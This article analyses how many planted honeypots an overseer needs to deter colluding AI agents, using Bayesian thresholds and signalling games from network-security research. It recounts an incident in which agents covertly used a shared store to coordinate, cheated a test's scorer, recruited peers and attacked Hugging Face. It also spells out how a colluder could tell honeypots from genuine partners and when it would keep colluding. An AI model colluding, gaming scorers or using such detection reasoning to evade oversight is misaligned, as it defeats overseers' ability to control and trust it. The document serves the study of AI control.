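# How many planted honeypots deter colluding AI agents: the Bayesian mathematics

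## The choice a colluding agent faces

A honeypot is a decoy that a defender plants to catch anyone who mistakes it for the real thing. The term comes from computer security, where it usually means a machine that looks like part of a working network but exists only to attract attackers. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, classify honeypots as a form of defensive deception. They explain that intruders often enter a network unnoticed and study it while the defenders know little about them, and that decoys offset some of this advantage.

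The same device can work against AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own. The overseer is the person or organisation that runs the agents. A colluder is an agent willing to cooperate with another agent against the overseer's wishes, and a genuine partner is another agent that would collude with it. A honeypot is a planted agent or staged offer that looks like a chance to collude and reports whoever accepts. With enough honeypots, a colluder can expect to lose more than it gains by accepting. The number needed depends on how much the colluder could gain or lose and how well it can tell honeypots from genuine partners.

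### Why the question arises for AI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to use a shared software store as a message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from the AI-evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat the test's scorer, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

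Trust between the agents became a problem only late. One agent worried that a message might come from an impostor, since anybody could post under any name, and at least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys so that they could sign their messages. A signature can show that two messages have the same author, but not what that author intends, and a honeypot could have signed its messages too. METR also used AI tools of uneven reliability to search the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human. It found three to six, and none of them followed through, so an overseer who wants informers among agents like these probably has to plant them.

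*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the tools human institutions use against collusion into five groups (sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance) and looks for the AI counterpart of each. A fine becomes a penalty on the agent's reward, the loss of some of its tools, or exclusion from the system. Immunity for the first cartel member to confess becomes immunity for the first agent to hand over its logs. Sealed bids become one-shot interactions in which no agent sees the others' moves in time to respond. The governance rule that nobody should regulate themselves becomes a requirement that separate teams tune the agents and set the detection thresholds.

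Honeypots borrow from two of these groups: the dedicated whistleblower agents that Idowu and colleagues propose, which earn reward for reporting collusion, and random audits, which can include controlled tests on a few isolated agents. Idowu and colleagues argue that whistleblowers need not identify collusion perfectly, because even an uncertain risk of detection can deter. That argument is qualitative, and quantifying it requires writing down the colluder's bet. They also note that threats of punishment are weakened because developers can copy, reset or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost, and the new version starts with a clean record. A punishment deters only if it affects something the agent still cares about when the punishment arrives.

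### Four outcomes

In an encounter, the colluder meets an apparent partner, which is either genuine or a honeypot. The colluder picks up some signal about which it faces, then accepts or declines.

| | Partner is genuine | Partner is a honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Colluder accepts | +G | −L |
| Colluder declines | 0 | 0 |

The gain G and the loss L are both measured relative to the payoff of declining, so the bottom row is all zeros. Suppose honest work is worth 5 to an agent, successful collusion 20, and getting caught −17. Then G is 15 and L is 22. If two agents would receive the same payoffs from successful collusion and from getting caught, the one that expects less from honest work has a larger G and a smaller L.

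The figures 15 and 22 come from *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015), which models an attacker facing a computer network in which some machines are honeypots. The defender describes each machine, truthfully or not. The attacker applies a test that sometimes exposes a false description, then attacks or withdraws. It gains 15 from breaking into a real machine, loses 22 from attacking a honeypot, and gets 0 from withdrawing. A colluding agent faces the same problem, with colluding in place of attacking and a genuine partner in place of a real machine. Pawlick and Zhu took the payoffs from an earlier model by Carroll and Grosu. They are sample values with no unit, not measurements of any attacker or AI agent. Doubling both figures would leave every choice the same, so the example only fixes their ratio, in which the colluder loses about one and a half times as much from a honeypot as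 it gains from a genuine partner.

### What counts as a positive reading

The signal can be anything that differs on average between genuine partners and honeypots, such as phrasing, timing, or knowledge that only a real peer would have. In one test for computers that Pawlick and Zhu describe, the attacker runs instructions that take longer on a virtual machine, which may well be a honeypot, than on a physical one, and treats any machine slower than some cut-off time as a trap. Network noise makes the timings of the two groups overlap, so the test misses some honeypots and rejects some real machines. A stricter cut-off misses fewer honeypots but rejects more real machines.

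For the colluder, a positive signal indicates a genuine partner. The false-positive rate α is the probability that the signal is positive when the partner is a honeypot, an error that gets the colluder caught. The false-negative rate β is the probability that the signal is negative when the partner is genuine, an error that makes the colluder miss a chance to collude.

Most honeypot research uses the opposite convention and treats evidence of deception as the positive event. Pawlick and Zhu's model does this, and *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019) likewise writes e = 1 for an alarm. Figures from work on evaluation awareness, the ability of an AI model to tell a test from real use, need the same care, since a study of how often models recognise tests would naturally treat "this is a test" as the positive. To convert from that convention, α is 1 minus the rate at which the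 detector catches honeypots, and β is its rate of false alarms on genuine partners.

| Signal | Alarm on a honeypot (Pawlick and Zhu) | False alarm on a real machine (Pawlick and Zhu) | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Skipping the conversion understates the strength of both signals. The usual measure of a signal's strength is the likelihood ratio Λ = (1 − β)/α, which is how strongly a "genuine" reading favours a genuine partner over a honeypot. It is 2.5 for the weak signal and 7 for the strong one. Copying Pawlick and Zhu's false-positive rate straight into α, and their rate of missed honeypots into β, would give 1.6 and 3 instead.

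Pawlick and Zhu use ε for the detection rate, whereas here it is the acting rate, defined below. Their defender can also disguise real machines as honeypots, but the conversion covers only the case in which honeypots pose as genuine partners and genuine partners are undisguised.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot share | h | fraction of apparent chances to collude that are honeypots | varies |
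| Honeypot ratio | r = h/(1 − h) | honeypots per genuine opportunity | varies |
| Gain | G | what the colluder wins with a genuine partner, against declining | 15 |
| Loss | L | what the colluder loses by accepting a honeypot, against declining | 22 |
| False-positive rate | α | chance of a "genuine" reading from a honeypot | 0.2 (weak), 0.1 (strong) |
| False-negative rate | β | chance of a "honeypot" reading from a genuine partner | 0.5 (weak), 0.3 (strong) |
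| Likelihood ratio | Λ = (1 − β)/α | weight of a "genuine" reading | 2.5 (weak), 7 (strong) |
| Acting rate | ε | probability that a colluder acts on an opportunity it would otherwise accept | 1 unless stated |

Realism is how hard honeypots are to tell from genuine partners, and perfect realism means Λ = 1. The deterrence threshold is the honeypot share, or ratio, above which an agent does better by refusing than by accepting. The audit budget is the number of honeypots that the overseer can run.

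### From a reading to a decision

Bayes' rule combines what the colluder believed before the signal with what the signal adds. Pawlick and Zhu give it in terms of probabilities. With the symbols above, the probability that the partner is genuine after a "genuine" reading is

(1 − β)(1 − h) / [(1 − β)(1 − h) + αh].

The probability that it is a honeypot has the same denominator, with αh on top. Dividing the first by the second removes the denominator, and what remains is the rule in odds form:

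odds of a genuine partner after the reading = (1 − h)/h × (1 − β)/α = Λ/r.

The first factor is the odds before the reading, and the second is the likelihood ratio Λ. If Λ = 1, the reading does not change the odds.

If the signal is weak and half of all apparent partners are honeypots, then h = 0.5 and r = 1. In 100 encounters, the colluder meets 50 genuine partners and 50 honeypots, and the signal reads "genuine" for 25 of the genuine partners and 10 of the honeypots. A "genuine" reading therefore raises the odds that a partner is genuine from 1:1 to 25:10, or 2.5:1, which is a probability of about 71%. A "honeypot" reading multiplies the odds by β/(1 − α), here 0.625, which lowers them to 25:40, a probability of about 38%.

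The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. In this example, after a "genuine" reading, accepting has an expected value of 25/35 × 15 − 10/35 × 22, or about +4.4, while declining has a value of 0.

### What the model assumes

The colluder picks whichever option has the higher expected value. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident did reason this way. One, which called itself 49903, considered an experiment on the scorer that might have made another cheat unnecessary. It dropped the plan after judging that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry more than a 20% risk of wrecking its own task. Others gave up their own prospects so that their peers could learn something. METR quotes one that was about to end its run early for the group: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." To represent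 such agents, the model has to include the benefit to peers in G and let L shrink towards zero for an agent that believes it has already failed. If the overseer's only threat is a failing score, it will do little to deter that agent. Agents that joined because everybody else had joined are harder to model, since they may not have weighed the options at all.

The colluder also knows h, G, L and the two error rates. Pawlick and Zhu similarly assume that their attacker knows the proportion of honeypots in the network and the power of its own detector. Real agents would have to guess these values, and an overseer might gain or lose by disclosing them.

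Lastly, the model assumes that encounters are independent, so the outcome of one gives no information about the next. Of the model's assumptions, this one fits the July incident least well. When one agent on the board tried to force a reset of its own environment and never reported back, others declared the damage permanent within minutes and told everyone not to repeat the test. Colluders that can talk to each other could share a honeypot's description just as fast. Honeypots built from the same template would then lose much of their realism after the first was exposed, and α, which the model holds fixed, would fall with every catch the overseer made public.

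## How many honeypots deter when they cannot be told apart

Suppose the honeypots are perfectly realistic, so that Λ = 1 and the colluder's signal tells it nothing. It then has only the honeypot share h to go on. If it accepts, it gains G with probability 1 − h and loses L with probability h, so the expected value of accepting is

(1 − h)G − hL.

Declining is worth 0, so accepting pays only while (1 − h)G is greater than hL. Solving for h gives the deterrence threshold:

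h = G/(G + L), or, as a ratio, r = G/L.

With G = 15 and L = 22, the threshold is 15/37, or about 41%, which is about 0.68 honeypots per genuine opportunity. If 40 of 100 apparent chances to collude are honeypots, a colluder that accepts all of them expects a total of 60 × 15 − 40 × 22 = +20. With 41 honeypots, the total is 59 × 15 − 41 × 22 = −17.

Pawlick and Zhu derive the same condition for an attacker that cannot detect honeypots, and their attacker also switches from attacking every machine to attacking none between 40% and 41% honeypots. The attacker's payoff hardly changes at that point, but the defender's jumps. In their example, the defender gets 5 when the attacker hits a honeypot, 1 for a real machine that isn't compromised and −10 for one that is. The defender therefore averages −4 per machine at 40% honeypots and about 0.6 at 41%. Pawlick and Zhu warn that, close to the threshold,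 a malicious attacker might accept a small loss to inflict a large one on the defender. An overseer should therefore plant more honeypots than the threshold requires, also because it has to guess G and L.

### Probability and severity

The economist Gary Becker used the same reasoning for crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people offend when they expect more from the offence than from spending their time and resources on something else. Let p be the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the monetary equivalent of the punishment, and U the offender's utility from a given income. The expected utility of offending is then

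pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

In this formula, a convicted offender keeps Y but loses f. A colluder that accepts a honeypot never receives G, because the honeypot offers no real gain. Becker's Y therefore corresponds to G, p to h, and f to G + L, which is 37 in the running example. For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, the formula reduces to Y − pf. In the honeypot notation this is G − h(G + L), which is zero at the threshold.

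If offenders are risk-neutral, only the product pf matters. An authority can halve the probability of conviction, double the punishment, and get the same number of offences for less money, since police and courts are expensive. Becker concludes that the cheapest policy would then be a probability close to zero combined with a very high punishment. He suggests that the cost of policing may explain why Anglo-Saxon countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but convicted few offenders. Offenders who like risk, however, respond more to a rise in p than to an equal percentage rise in f, while those who dislike risk respond more to the rise in f.

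An overseer can likewise use fewer honeypots by raising the loss L. To halve the threshold share from about 41% to 20%, it must double G + L from 37 to 74, which means raising L from 22 to 59 while G stays at 15. The ratio r = G/L, the number of honeypots needed per genuine opportunity, is simpler to work with because doubling L halves it.

When the prize is very large, the ratio reflects the overseer's workload better than the share does. If successful collusion would free the agents from oversight permanently, G might be 100 times L. The threshold share is then 99%, about two and a half times the 41% of the running example, but the overseer needs 100 honeypots per genuine opportunity instead of 0.68. The required ratio also rises as L shrinks. At L = 0 no number of honeypots is enough, because a colluder loses nothing by accepting every apparent opportunity and may gain G.

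*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's model to the training of language models. The language model benefits from misbehaving whether or not an auditor checks its answer, and an audit that finds misbehaviour reduces its reward by a fixed amount. Auditing deters only if the audit probability times this reduction exceeds the benefit. If the benefit is larger than the reduction, even auditing every answer fails, because the model keeps the benefit after the audit. Honeypots avoid this problem because they have no prize for the colluder to keep. Any loss above zero therefore gives a threshold below 100%, though perhaps one that the overseer cannot reach.

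Audits of real collusion still help, because they reduce G. Suppose audits catch one in ten real collusions, and a caught colluder loses 22 and gains nothing. G then falls from 15 to 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 22 = 11.3, and the threshold share falls from 41% to 34%.

### What an AI agent can lose

There is no obvious way to deter software with fines or prison. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) examines whether the law on human agents, such as employees and brokers, can apply to AI. Self-interest is the main source of trouble with human agents, but the paper finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue it. An agent without self-interest may have nothing to lose from a penalty. The agents in the July 2026 incident did pursue good test scores, however, and a penalty could have targeted those.

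The threshold formula covers only agents that anticipate the penalty, as Becker's offender must. In Agarwal and colleagues' work, the penalty is a training update to the model's weights, which makes the penalised behaviour less likely whether or not the model anticipated the update. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which compares incidents of AI misbehaviour, finds no recorded case of agents anticipating a sanction in the way that classical deterrence requires. It also warns that if training is the only penalty, it may teach evasion unless developers keep the signals they penalise separate from those they monitor. For honeypots, evasion would mean learning to recognise them.

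The penalty most clearly within an overseer's power is to stop running the agent. Becker's treatment of prison suggests how to price this. He measures the cost of a sentence as the discounted sum of the earnings that the prisoner gives up, plus the value of lost consumption and freedom, so the same sentence generally costs more to someone who could earn more outside. Suppose an agent gets value w from each period of honest operation and values the next period at a fraction d of the current one. If it accepts a honeypot and the overseer shuts it down at the end of the period, it loses

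L = dw + d²w + d³w + … = dw/(1 − d).

With w = 1 and d = 0.99, L is 99 and the threshold falls to 15/114, or about 13%, which is one honeypot for every 6.6 genuine opportunities. Even an agent that values all periods equally would use a discount factor of d = 0.99 if the overseer had a 1% chance of replacing it in any period regardless of what the agent does.

The table keeps G at 15 and w at 1, so that one successful collusion is worth 15 periods of honest work.

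| Discount factor d | Loss L | Threshold share | Honeypots per genuine opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none is enough | none is enough |
| 0.5 | 1 | 94% | 15 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 63% | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 13% | 0.15 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1.5% | 0.015 |

Agents that run for a short time are therefore hard to deter with the threat of shutdown. An agent on its last task has d = 0, so no share of honeypots will deter it.

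Shutdown also fails if the agent values its operation only for the chance to collude. It might seem that such an agent would decline today's offer to protect its future chances. But it faces the same choice tomorrow, and if it always declines, it never gains anything. Suppose instead that it accepts one offer per period until a honeypot catches it. The value V of this policy satisfies V = (1 − h)(G + dV), which gives

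V = (1 − h)G / (1 − d(1 − h)).

V is positive for any h below 1, and is still about 1.7 with 90% honeypots and d = 0.99. Declining once and accepting from then on is worth only dV, which is less than V, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. It might wait if it expected better or safer chances later, but that would only postpone collusion. To deter it permanently, w has to be above zero.

The July incident gives some evidence that agents were more willing to take part when they had less to lose by abandoning honest work. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) models the incident as a game among many interchangeable agents. Reading the message board gave an agent the answer to its task, but the agents believed that the scorer might check how they had got it. Suppose a passing score counts as 1 and the agents believed the probability of a check was π. An agent with an impossible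 task could expect 0 if it stayed away and 1 − π if it read the board, so it had nothing to lose by reading it. For an agent that could solve its own task, reading the board lowered the expected score from 1 to 1 − π.

The tasks discussed on the board are consistent with this. Graber cites OpenAI's finding that 93% of them came from the 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Agents recruiting for the attack similarly told others that they were already compromised and so faced "NO scoring value loss". Nobody had planted honeypots, so this evidence concerns the risk of a failing score. Graber also assumes that an agent with a solvable task would certainly have passed, which he says overstates what it stood to lose. Still, an overseer that gives its agents impossible tasks probably weakens its own honeypots, because such tasks push w towards zero.

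w includes only the difference that the agent's own survival makes. An agent that cares about some result and expects a copy to carry on the same work may lose very little when the overseer shuts it down.

### Which encounters count

The honeypot share is the fraction of apparent chances to collude that are honeypots, so an agent's routine work does not lower it. Suppose an agent has 10,000 interactions, of which 9,900 are routine, 59 are genuine chances to collude and 41 are honeypots. Honeypots are 0.41% of all interactions but 41% of apparent chances to collude. A colluder weighing an offer already knows that the interaction isn't routine, so it faces a 41% chance that the offer is a honeypot, which is just enough to deter it.

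In a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Roger Grosse sketched how a developer might argue that a more dangerous model is safe to deploy. One commenter in *Anthropic three sketches of ASL 4 safety case components*, an online discussion of the post, notes that a model deployed on many more examples than it is tested on can be fairly confident that any given example is real. For collusion, the comparison should include only examples that offer an opportunity to collude. If those are rare in real use, a modest number of honeypots can still make up a large share of the opportunities.

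The colluder also decides how to group encounters. Suppose an overseer plants 50 honeypots among 50 genuine opportunities, so that honeypots make up 50% of the total. The overseer puts 45 of them in a chat channel and 5 in shared files, while the genuine opportunities are split evenly between the two. The honeypot share is then 45/70, or 64%, in chat, but only 5/30, or 17%, in the files. A colluder facing the payoffs of the running example would decline everything in chat and accept everything in the files. Planting honeypots in the official channels would have left the share at zero on the message board that the July agents improvised.

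The size of the prize also divides encounters into separate groups. At L = 22, deterring collusion on an offer worth 150 instead of 15 takes 6.8 honeypots per genuine opportunity, so an overseer that stages only small offers does not deter collusion on large ones.

### When real opportunities are numerous

In the same discussion, one commenter suggests that honeypots could be enough if a model cannot tell them from real opportunities and overseers make them in large numbers. Another agrees but calls this impractical when there are very many real opportunities, such as when every programming task is one. The ratio formula shows when this objection holds.

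For N genuine opportunities, the overseer needs N × G/L honeypots, although the threshold itself doesn't depend on N. If each of the 70,000 messages on the July board had been a separate opportunity worth G = 15, the overseer would have needed about 48,000 honeypot messages at L = 22, or 11,000 at L = 99. If each of the 1,200 agents had instead faced a single decision about whether to take part, about 820 or 180 honeypots would have been enough. The way of counting opportunities changes the answer by a factor of nearly 60, compared with 4.5 for the choice of L.

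The objection is right if the audit budget is fixed. With B honeypots, the overseer can deter only while the number of genuine opportunities, N, is below B × L/G. At G = 15, a budget of 1,000 covers about 1,470 genuine opportunities if L = 22 and 6,600 if L = 99. Beyond that, honeypots still catch colluders that accept, but they no longer give a colluder a reason to decline. If an agent does a million programming tasks and each is a genuine opportunity, a budget of 1,000 deters only if L is above 15,000, the equivalent of 15,000 periods of honest work.

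The objection is weaker if the overseer can produce honeypots automatically from ordinary tasks. At L = 99, the overseer needs 15 honeypots for every 99 real tasks, so the agent's workload grows by about 15% whether it does a thousand tasks or a million. Some overseers could handle that. The overseer also needs fewer honeypots when the colluders gain less from each task. If collusion on a single programming task is worth only 0.15, about 1,500 honeypots are enough for a million tasks. The objection is strongest when any one of the tasks could give the colluders a decisive advantage, because the gain, G, is then large for every task and the overseer has to protect them all.

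## How errors in the signal change the best response

A colluder with a usable signal has two decisions to make: whether to accept after a "genuine" reading, and whether to accept after a "honeypot" reading. In either case, accepting pays if the odds that the partner is genuine, times the gain G, exceed the loss L. Bayes' rule puts the odds after a "genuine" reading at (1 − β)/α divided by r, the number of honeypots per genuine opportunity. Accepting therefore pays while

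r < [(1 − β)/α] × G/L.

The odds after a "honeypot" reading are β/(1 − α) divided by r, so accepting then pays only while

r < [β/(1 − α)] × G/L.

Each threshold is the perfect-realism threshold G/L multiplied by the factor by which the reading changes the odds that the target is genuine. As long as the signal carries some information, a "genuine" reading raises those odds and puts its threshold above G/L, while a "honeypot" reading lowers them and puts its threshold below G/L.

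### Three regimes

When r is below both thresholds, the colluder accepts everyone, because accepting is worth the risk even after a "honeypot" reading. When r is between the thresholds, it accepts only those without a "honeypot" reading. When r is above both, it accepts no one.

In the running example, G/L is 15/22, or 0.68. The weak signal, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, multiplies G/L by 0.625 after a "honeypot" reading and by 2.5 after a "genuine" one. The strong signal, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, instead multiplies G/L by one third and by 7, respectively. The table gives the resulting honeypot shares, with the ratio r in brackets.

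| Signal | Accepts everyone | Follows the signal | Accepts no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 41% (0.68) | – | above 41% (0.68) |
| Weak | below 30% (0.43) | 30% to 63% | above 63% (1.70) |
| Strong | below 19% (0.23) | 19% to 83% | above 83% (4.77) |

In the earlier example of 50 genuine partners and 50 honeypots, the colluder would lose 350 by accepting everyone, so without a signal it declines. It gains 155 by following the weak signal and 415 by following the strong one, which leads it to accept 35 genuine partners and 5 honeypots.

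What the overseer presumably cares about most is how many genuine opportunities end in collusion. The next table counts them per 100 genuine opportunities.

| Honeypots planted | No signal | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between the thresholds, extra honeypots do not reduce collusion. If the colluder has the weak signal and the overseer goes from 50 honeypots to 150, the overseer's catches rise from 10 to 30, but the colluder still takes 50 genuine opportunities. The extra honeypots may be worth having if each catch removes a dangerous agent, but they don't deter collusion until there are more than 170.

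Catches are also a poor measure of how much collusion remains. A colluder that follows the weak signal accepts 20% of honeypots and 50% of genuine offers. An overseer that assumes the rates are equal would underestimate real collusion by a factor of 2.5, the likelihood ratio Λ. With the strong signal, the factor is 7.

### What each error does to the thresholds

Raising either error rate makes the signal less useful and narrows the range in which the colluder follows it. The two errors have effects of different sizes, as some changes to the weak signal show.

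| Change to the weak signal | α | β | Accepts everyone below | Accepts no one above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 30% | 63% |
| α raised | 0.4 | 0.5 | 36% | 46% |
| β raised | 0.2 | 0.7 | 37% | 51% |
| α halved | 0.1 | 0.5 | 27% | 77% |
| β halved | 0.2 | 0.25 | 18% | 72% |

The number of honeypots required for full deterrence is inversely proportional to α, the rate at which the colluder mistakes honeypots for genuine partners, so halving α doubles the number required. Lowering β, the rate at which the colluder misses genuine partners, has a limited effect by comparison. A colluder that recognised every genuine partner (β = 0) but fell for one honeypot in five would decline every opportunity once honeypots made up more than 77% of them. One that missed half of its genuine partners but fell for only one honeypot in a hundred would keep colluding until there were 34 honeypots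 per genuine opportunity, a honeypot share of 97%.

At α = 0, no number of honeypots is enough to deter all collusion. If genuine partners can sometimes show a sign that no honeypot can reproduce, the colluder can wait for that sign and accept without risk. Even if the sign appeared in only 1% of genuine encounters, collusion would continue in that 1% however many honeypots the overseer planted.

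The rate β matters more for the lower threshold, which is proportional to it. Between the thresholds, the colluder takes a fraction 1 − β of its genuine opportunities, so β also determines how much collusion remains.

So far the two error rates have been fixed, but a colluder may be able to lower one by raising the other if it changes its cut-off. Suppose the holder of the weak signal can also apply a stricter cut-off, with invented values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.8. At two honeypots per genuine opportunity, the original cut-off is no longer profitable. Under the stricter one, a colluder that meets 100 genuine partners and 200 honeypots accepts 20 and 10 of them respectively, and gains 300 − 220 = 80. It stops colluding only above 2.7 honeypots per genuine opportunity, a honeypot share of 73%. For full deterrence, r has to exceed G/L times the likelihood ratio of the most convincing reading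 the colluder can get. Error rates measured at a single cut-off can understate the ratio required.

### When testing a partner costs something

Carroll and Grosu (2011), in *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security*, modelled a network whose defender can disguise honeypots as normal systems and normal systems as honeypots. The attacker can attack, withdraw, or test a system and use the result to decide whether to attack. As Pawlick and Zhu describe it, the attacker gives up some payoff to test either kind of system, but testing reduces its loss if the system is a honeypot.

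The running example's payoffs come from this model. The attacker's G of 15 is the benefit of breaking into a normal system minus the effort of attacking, and its L of 22 is that same effort plus a further loss for hitting a honeypot. More effort therefore lowers G and raises L. If accepting an offer took a colluder 2 more units of effort, G would fall to 13 and L would rise to 24. The perfect-realism threshold would then drop from 41% to 35%, so an overseer that made collusion take more effort would need fewer honeypots, even if the reward stayed the same.

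The cost of testing can be added to the two-threshold model as well. A colluder that follows its signal expects

(1 − h)(1 − β)G − hαL

per encounter. With the weak signal this is 7.5 − 11.9h. The signal is worth most to the colluder at a honeypot share of 41%, where accepting everyone and accepting no one are equally good and both yield nothing. There the weak signal adds about 2.7 per encounter and the strong one about 5.4. Below 30% or above 63% the weak signal adds nothing, because the colluder would do the same thing whatever the reading.

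If each test reduces the colluder's payoff by 1, the range in which it uses the weak signal shrinks from 30–63% to about 34–55%. The overseer then needs 1.2 honeypots per genuine opportunity for full deterrence, instead of 1.7. If each test reduces the payoff by 2.7 or more, the colluder never tests and the threshold returns to 41%. Testing a partner with probing questions, for example, takes time and risks giving the colluder away.

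### Signalling games with evidence

Carroll and Grosu's model is a signalling game, in which a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message about it, and the receiver then acts. Here the defender knows which machines are honeypots, and its message is how it presents each one to the attacker. Carroll and Grosu look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone and the attacker's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule.

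No equilibrium exists in which the defender's labels fully reveal which machines are honeypots. The attacker would attack all the normal machines and avoid the honeypots, so the defender would do better by swapping the labels. In their survey, Pawlick and colleagues report that Carroll and Grosu found two other kinds of equilibrium. In some, the defender gives every machine the same label, which tells the attacker nothing. In others, the defender randomises the labels, which reveals part of the truth. The survey also covers a later variant by Çeker and colleagues in which false labels reduce the defender's payoff, so fully revealing labels can be an equilibrium for some payoffs.

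Pawlick and Zhu replaced the test, which carried a payoff penalty, with a detector that carries no penalty but can make mistakes. They called the result a signalling game with evidence. The detector is more likely to raise an alarm when the defender's label is false than when it is true. The attacker updates its belief after seeing the label, and again after seeing whether there is an alarm, before it decides.

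If an alarm is equally likely for true and false labels, the detector is useless and the game reduces to the perfect-realism bet, with its jump between 40% and 41% honeypots. If the detector is perfect, honeypots deter nothing because the attacker avoids every honeypot and attacks every normal machine.

Between these extremes, Pawlick and Zhu solved the game numerically. An attacker with the detector behind the weak signal still attacks every machine when very few are honeypots and withdraws from every machine when very many are. Over a wide middle range, its choice depends on whether the detector raises an alarm. Full deterrence takes more honeypots than it does without a detector. At 50% honeypots, an attacker without a detector stays away and the defender's payoff averages 0.5 per machine. With the detector, that average falls to about −2. The detector behind the strong signal widens the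 middle range further.

Pawlick and Zhu also checked whether the game has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises. For each of three imperfect detectors, they found one with 10% honeypots and with 80%, but not with 40%.

### How the defender can gain from the attacker's detector

Pawlick and Zhu found that an attacker's ability to spot honeypots can sometimes help the defender. When normal systems make up about 60% to 70% of the network, the defender does better if the attacker has the weaker of the two detectors than if it has none.

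A network of 60 normal machines and 40 honeypots shows why. For simplicity, suppose the defender labels every machine "normal". The defender's payoffs are again −10 for a compromised normal machine, 1 for an intact one and 5 for an attacked honeypot.

| | No detector | Weak detector |
|---|---|---|
| Normal machines attacked | 60 | 30 |
| Honeypots attacked | 40 | 8 |
| Attacker's total | +20 | +274 |
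| Defender's total | −400 | −230 |

Without a detector, the attacker has just enough reason to attack every machine. With one, it avoids most of the honeypots, which lowers the defender's payoff by 160, but false alarms also make it leave half of the normal machines alone, which raises the defender's payoff by 330. The attacker gains too, since it avoids most of its losses.

The defender's benefit comes entirely from the detector's false alarms on normal machines (β). At 40 honeypots, a more accurate detector helps the defender less. The defender's total is −382 with the strong detector and −600 with a perfect one, which is worse than with no detector. The order can reverse when there are fewer honeypots. At 25 honeypots in 100 machines, the weak detector doesn't change the attacker's behaviour, but the strong one makes the attacker selective and improves the defender's total from −625 to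 −490.

This helps an overseer only modestly, because the gain exists only below the perfect-realism threshold, where there are too few honeypots to deter even a colluder with no signal. One more honeypot in 100 would deter that colluder altogether, which is far better for the overseer than facing a selective one. An overseer that can add the extra honeypots therefore has good reason to prefer colluders that cannot recognise them. An overseer that can't add them may still benefit if a colluder often mistakes its real partners for honeypots.

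### What the later papers prove

The 2015 results for imperfect detectors were numerical. *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017), a two-page poster, then listed, for five ranges of the honeypot share, the equilibria in which no player randomises. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) supplied the proofs and also solved the middle range.

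In the 2018 version, the defender's message is how busy a machine looks. Real users keep normal machines busy, so a honeypot poses as normal by running programs that imitate users. An attacker may notice that all the traffic comes from one automated source, or that nobody ever clicks the desktop icons. With the detector rates 0.9 and 0.3 and the payoffs 15 and 22, the formulas give these ranges:

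| Honeypot share | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| below 9% | makes all machines look alike, either way | attacks everything |
| 9% to 19% | makes everything look normal | attacks everything |
| 19% to 67% | randomises | responds to the alarm |
| 67% to 83% | makes everything look like a honeypot | withdraws from everything |
| above 83% | makes all machines look alike, either way | withdraws from everything |

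When every machine looks normal, the attacker's best response changes at the strong signal's two thresholds, 19% and 83%. A colluder faces the same problem when honeypots pose as genuine partners.

In the middle range, making all machines look alike is not a stable strategy. If they all look normal, the detector exposes 90% of the honeypots, and the attacker attacks only the other 10%. An undisguised honeypot would set off a false alarm 30% of the time, and the attacker would then take it for a disguised normal machine and attack it. Leaving a honeypot undisguised would therefore triple its chance of being attacked. In the equilibrium that Pawlick and colleagues derive for a share of 28%, the defender leaves about 47% of honeypots undisguised and makes about 9% of normal machines look like honeypots.

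They also prove that, wherever the equilibrium is unique, aggressive detectors lead the defender to label at least half of its machines truthfully, and conservative ones at most half. An aggressive detector favours catching false labels over avoiding false alarms, and a conservative one does the reverse. By their formula for the middle range, a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3 lead the defender to label 75% of machines truthfully, while rates of 0.7 and 0.1, which are equally far apart, lead it to label only 25% truthfully. The proof assumes that the attacker gains as much from a correct attack as from a correct withdrawal, so it doesn't strictly cover payoffs of 15 and 22.

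In this fuller analysis too, the defender can, surprisingly, gain when the attacker has a more accurate detector. Pawlick and colleagues compare three detectors and find that, at 10% honeypots, the defender does best against the most accurate one, because the attacker starts to heed the alarm instead of attacking everything. At 40% honeypots, the defender does best against the least accurate one.

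### A genuine partner does not work for the overseer

In these games, the defender owns both the normal machines and the honeypots and can disguise either. An overseer also runs its agents, but a genuine partner wants the colluder to recognise it, so it will not help to hide the difference between itself and a honeypot.

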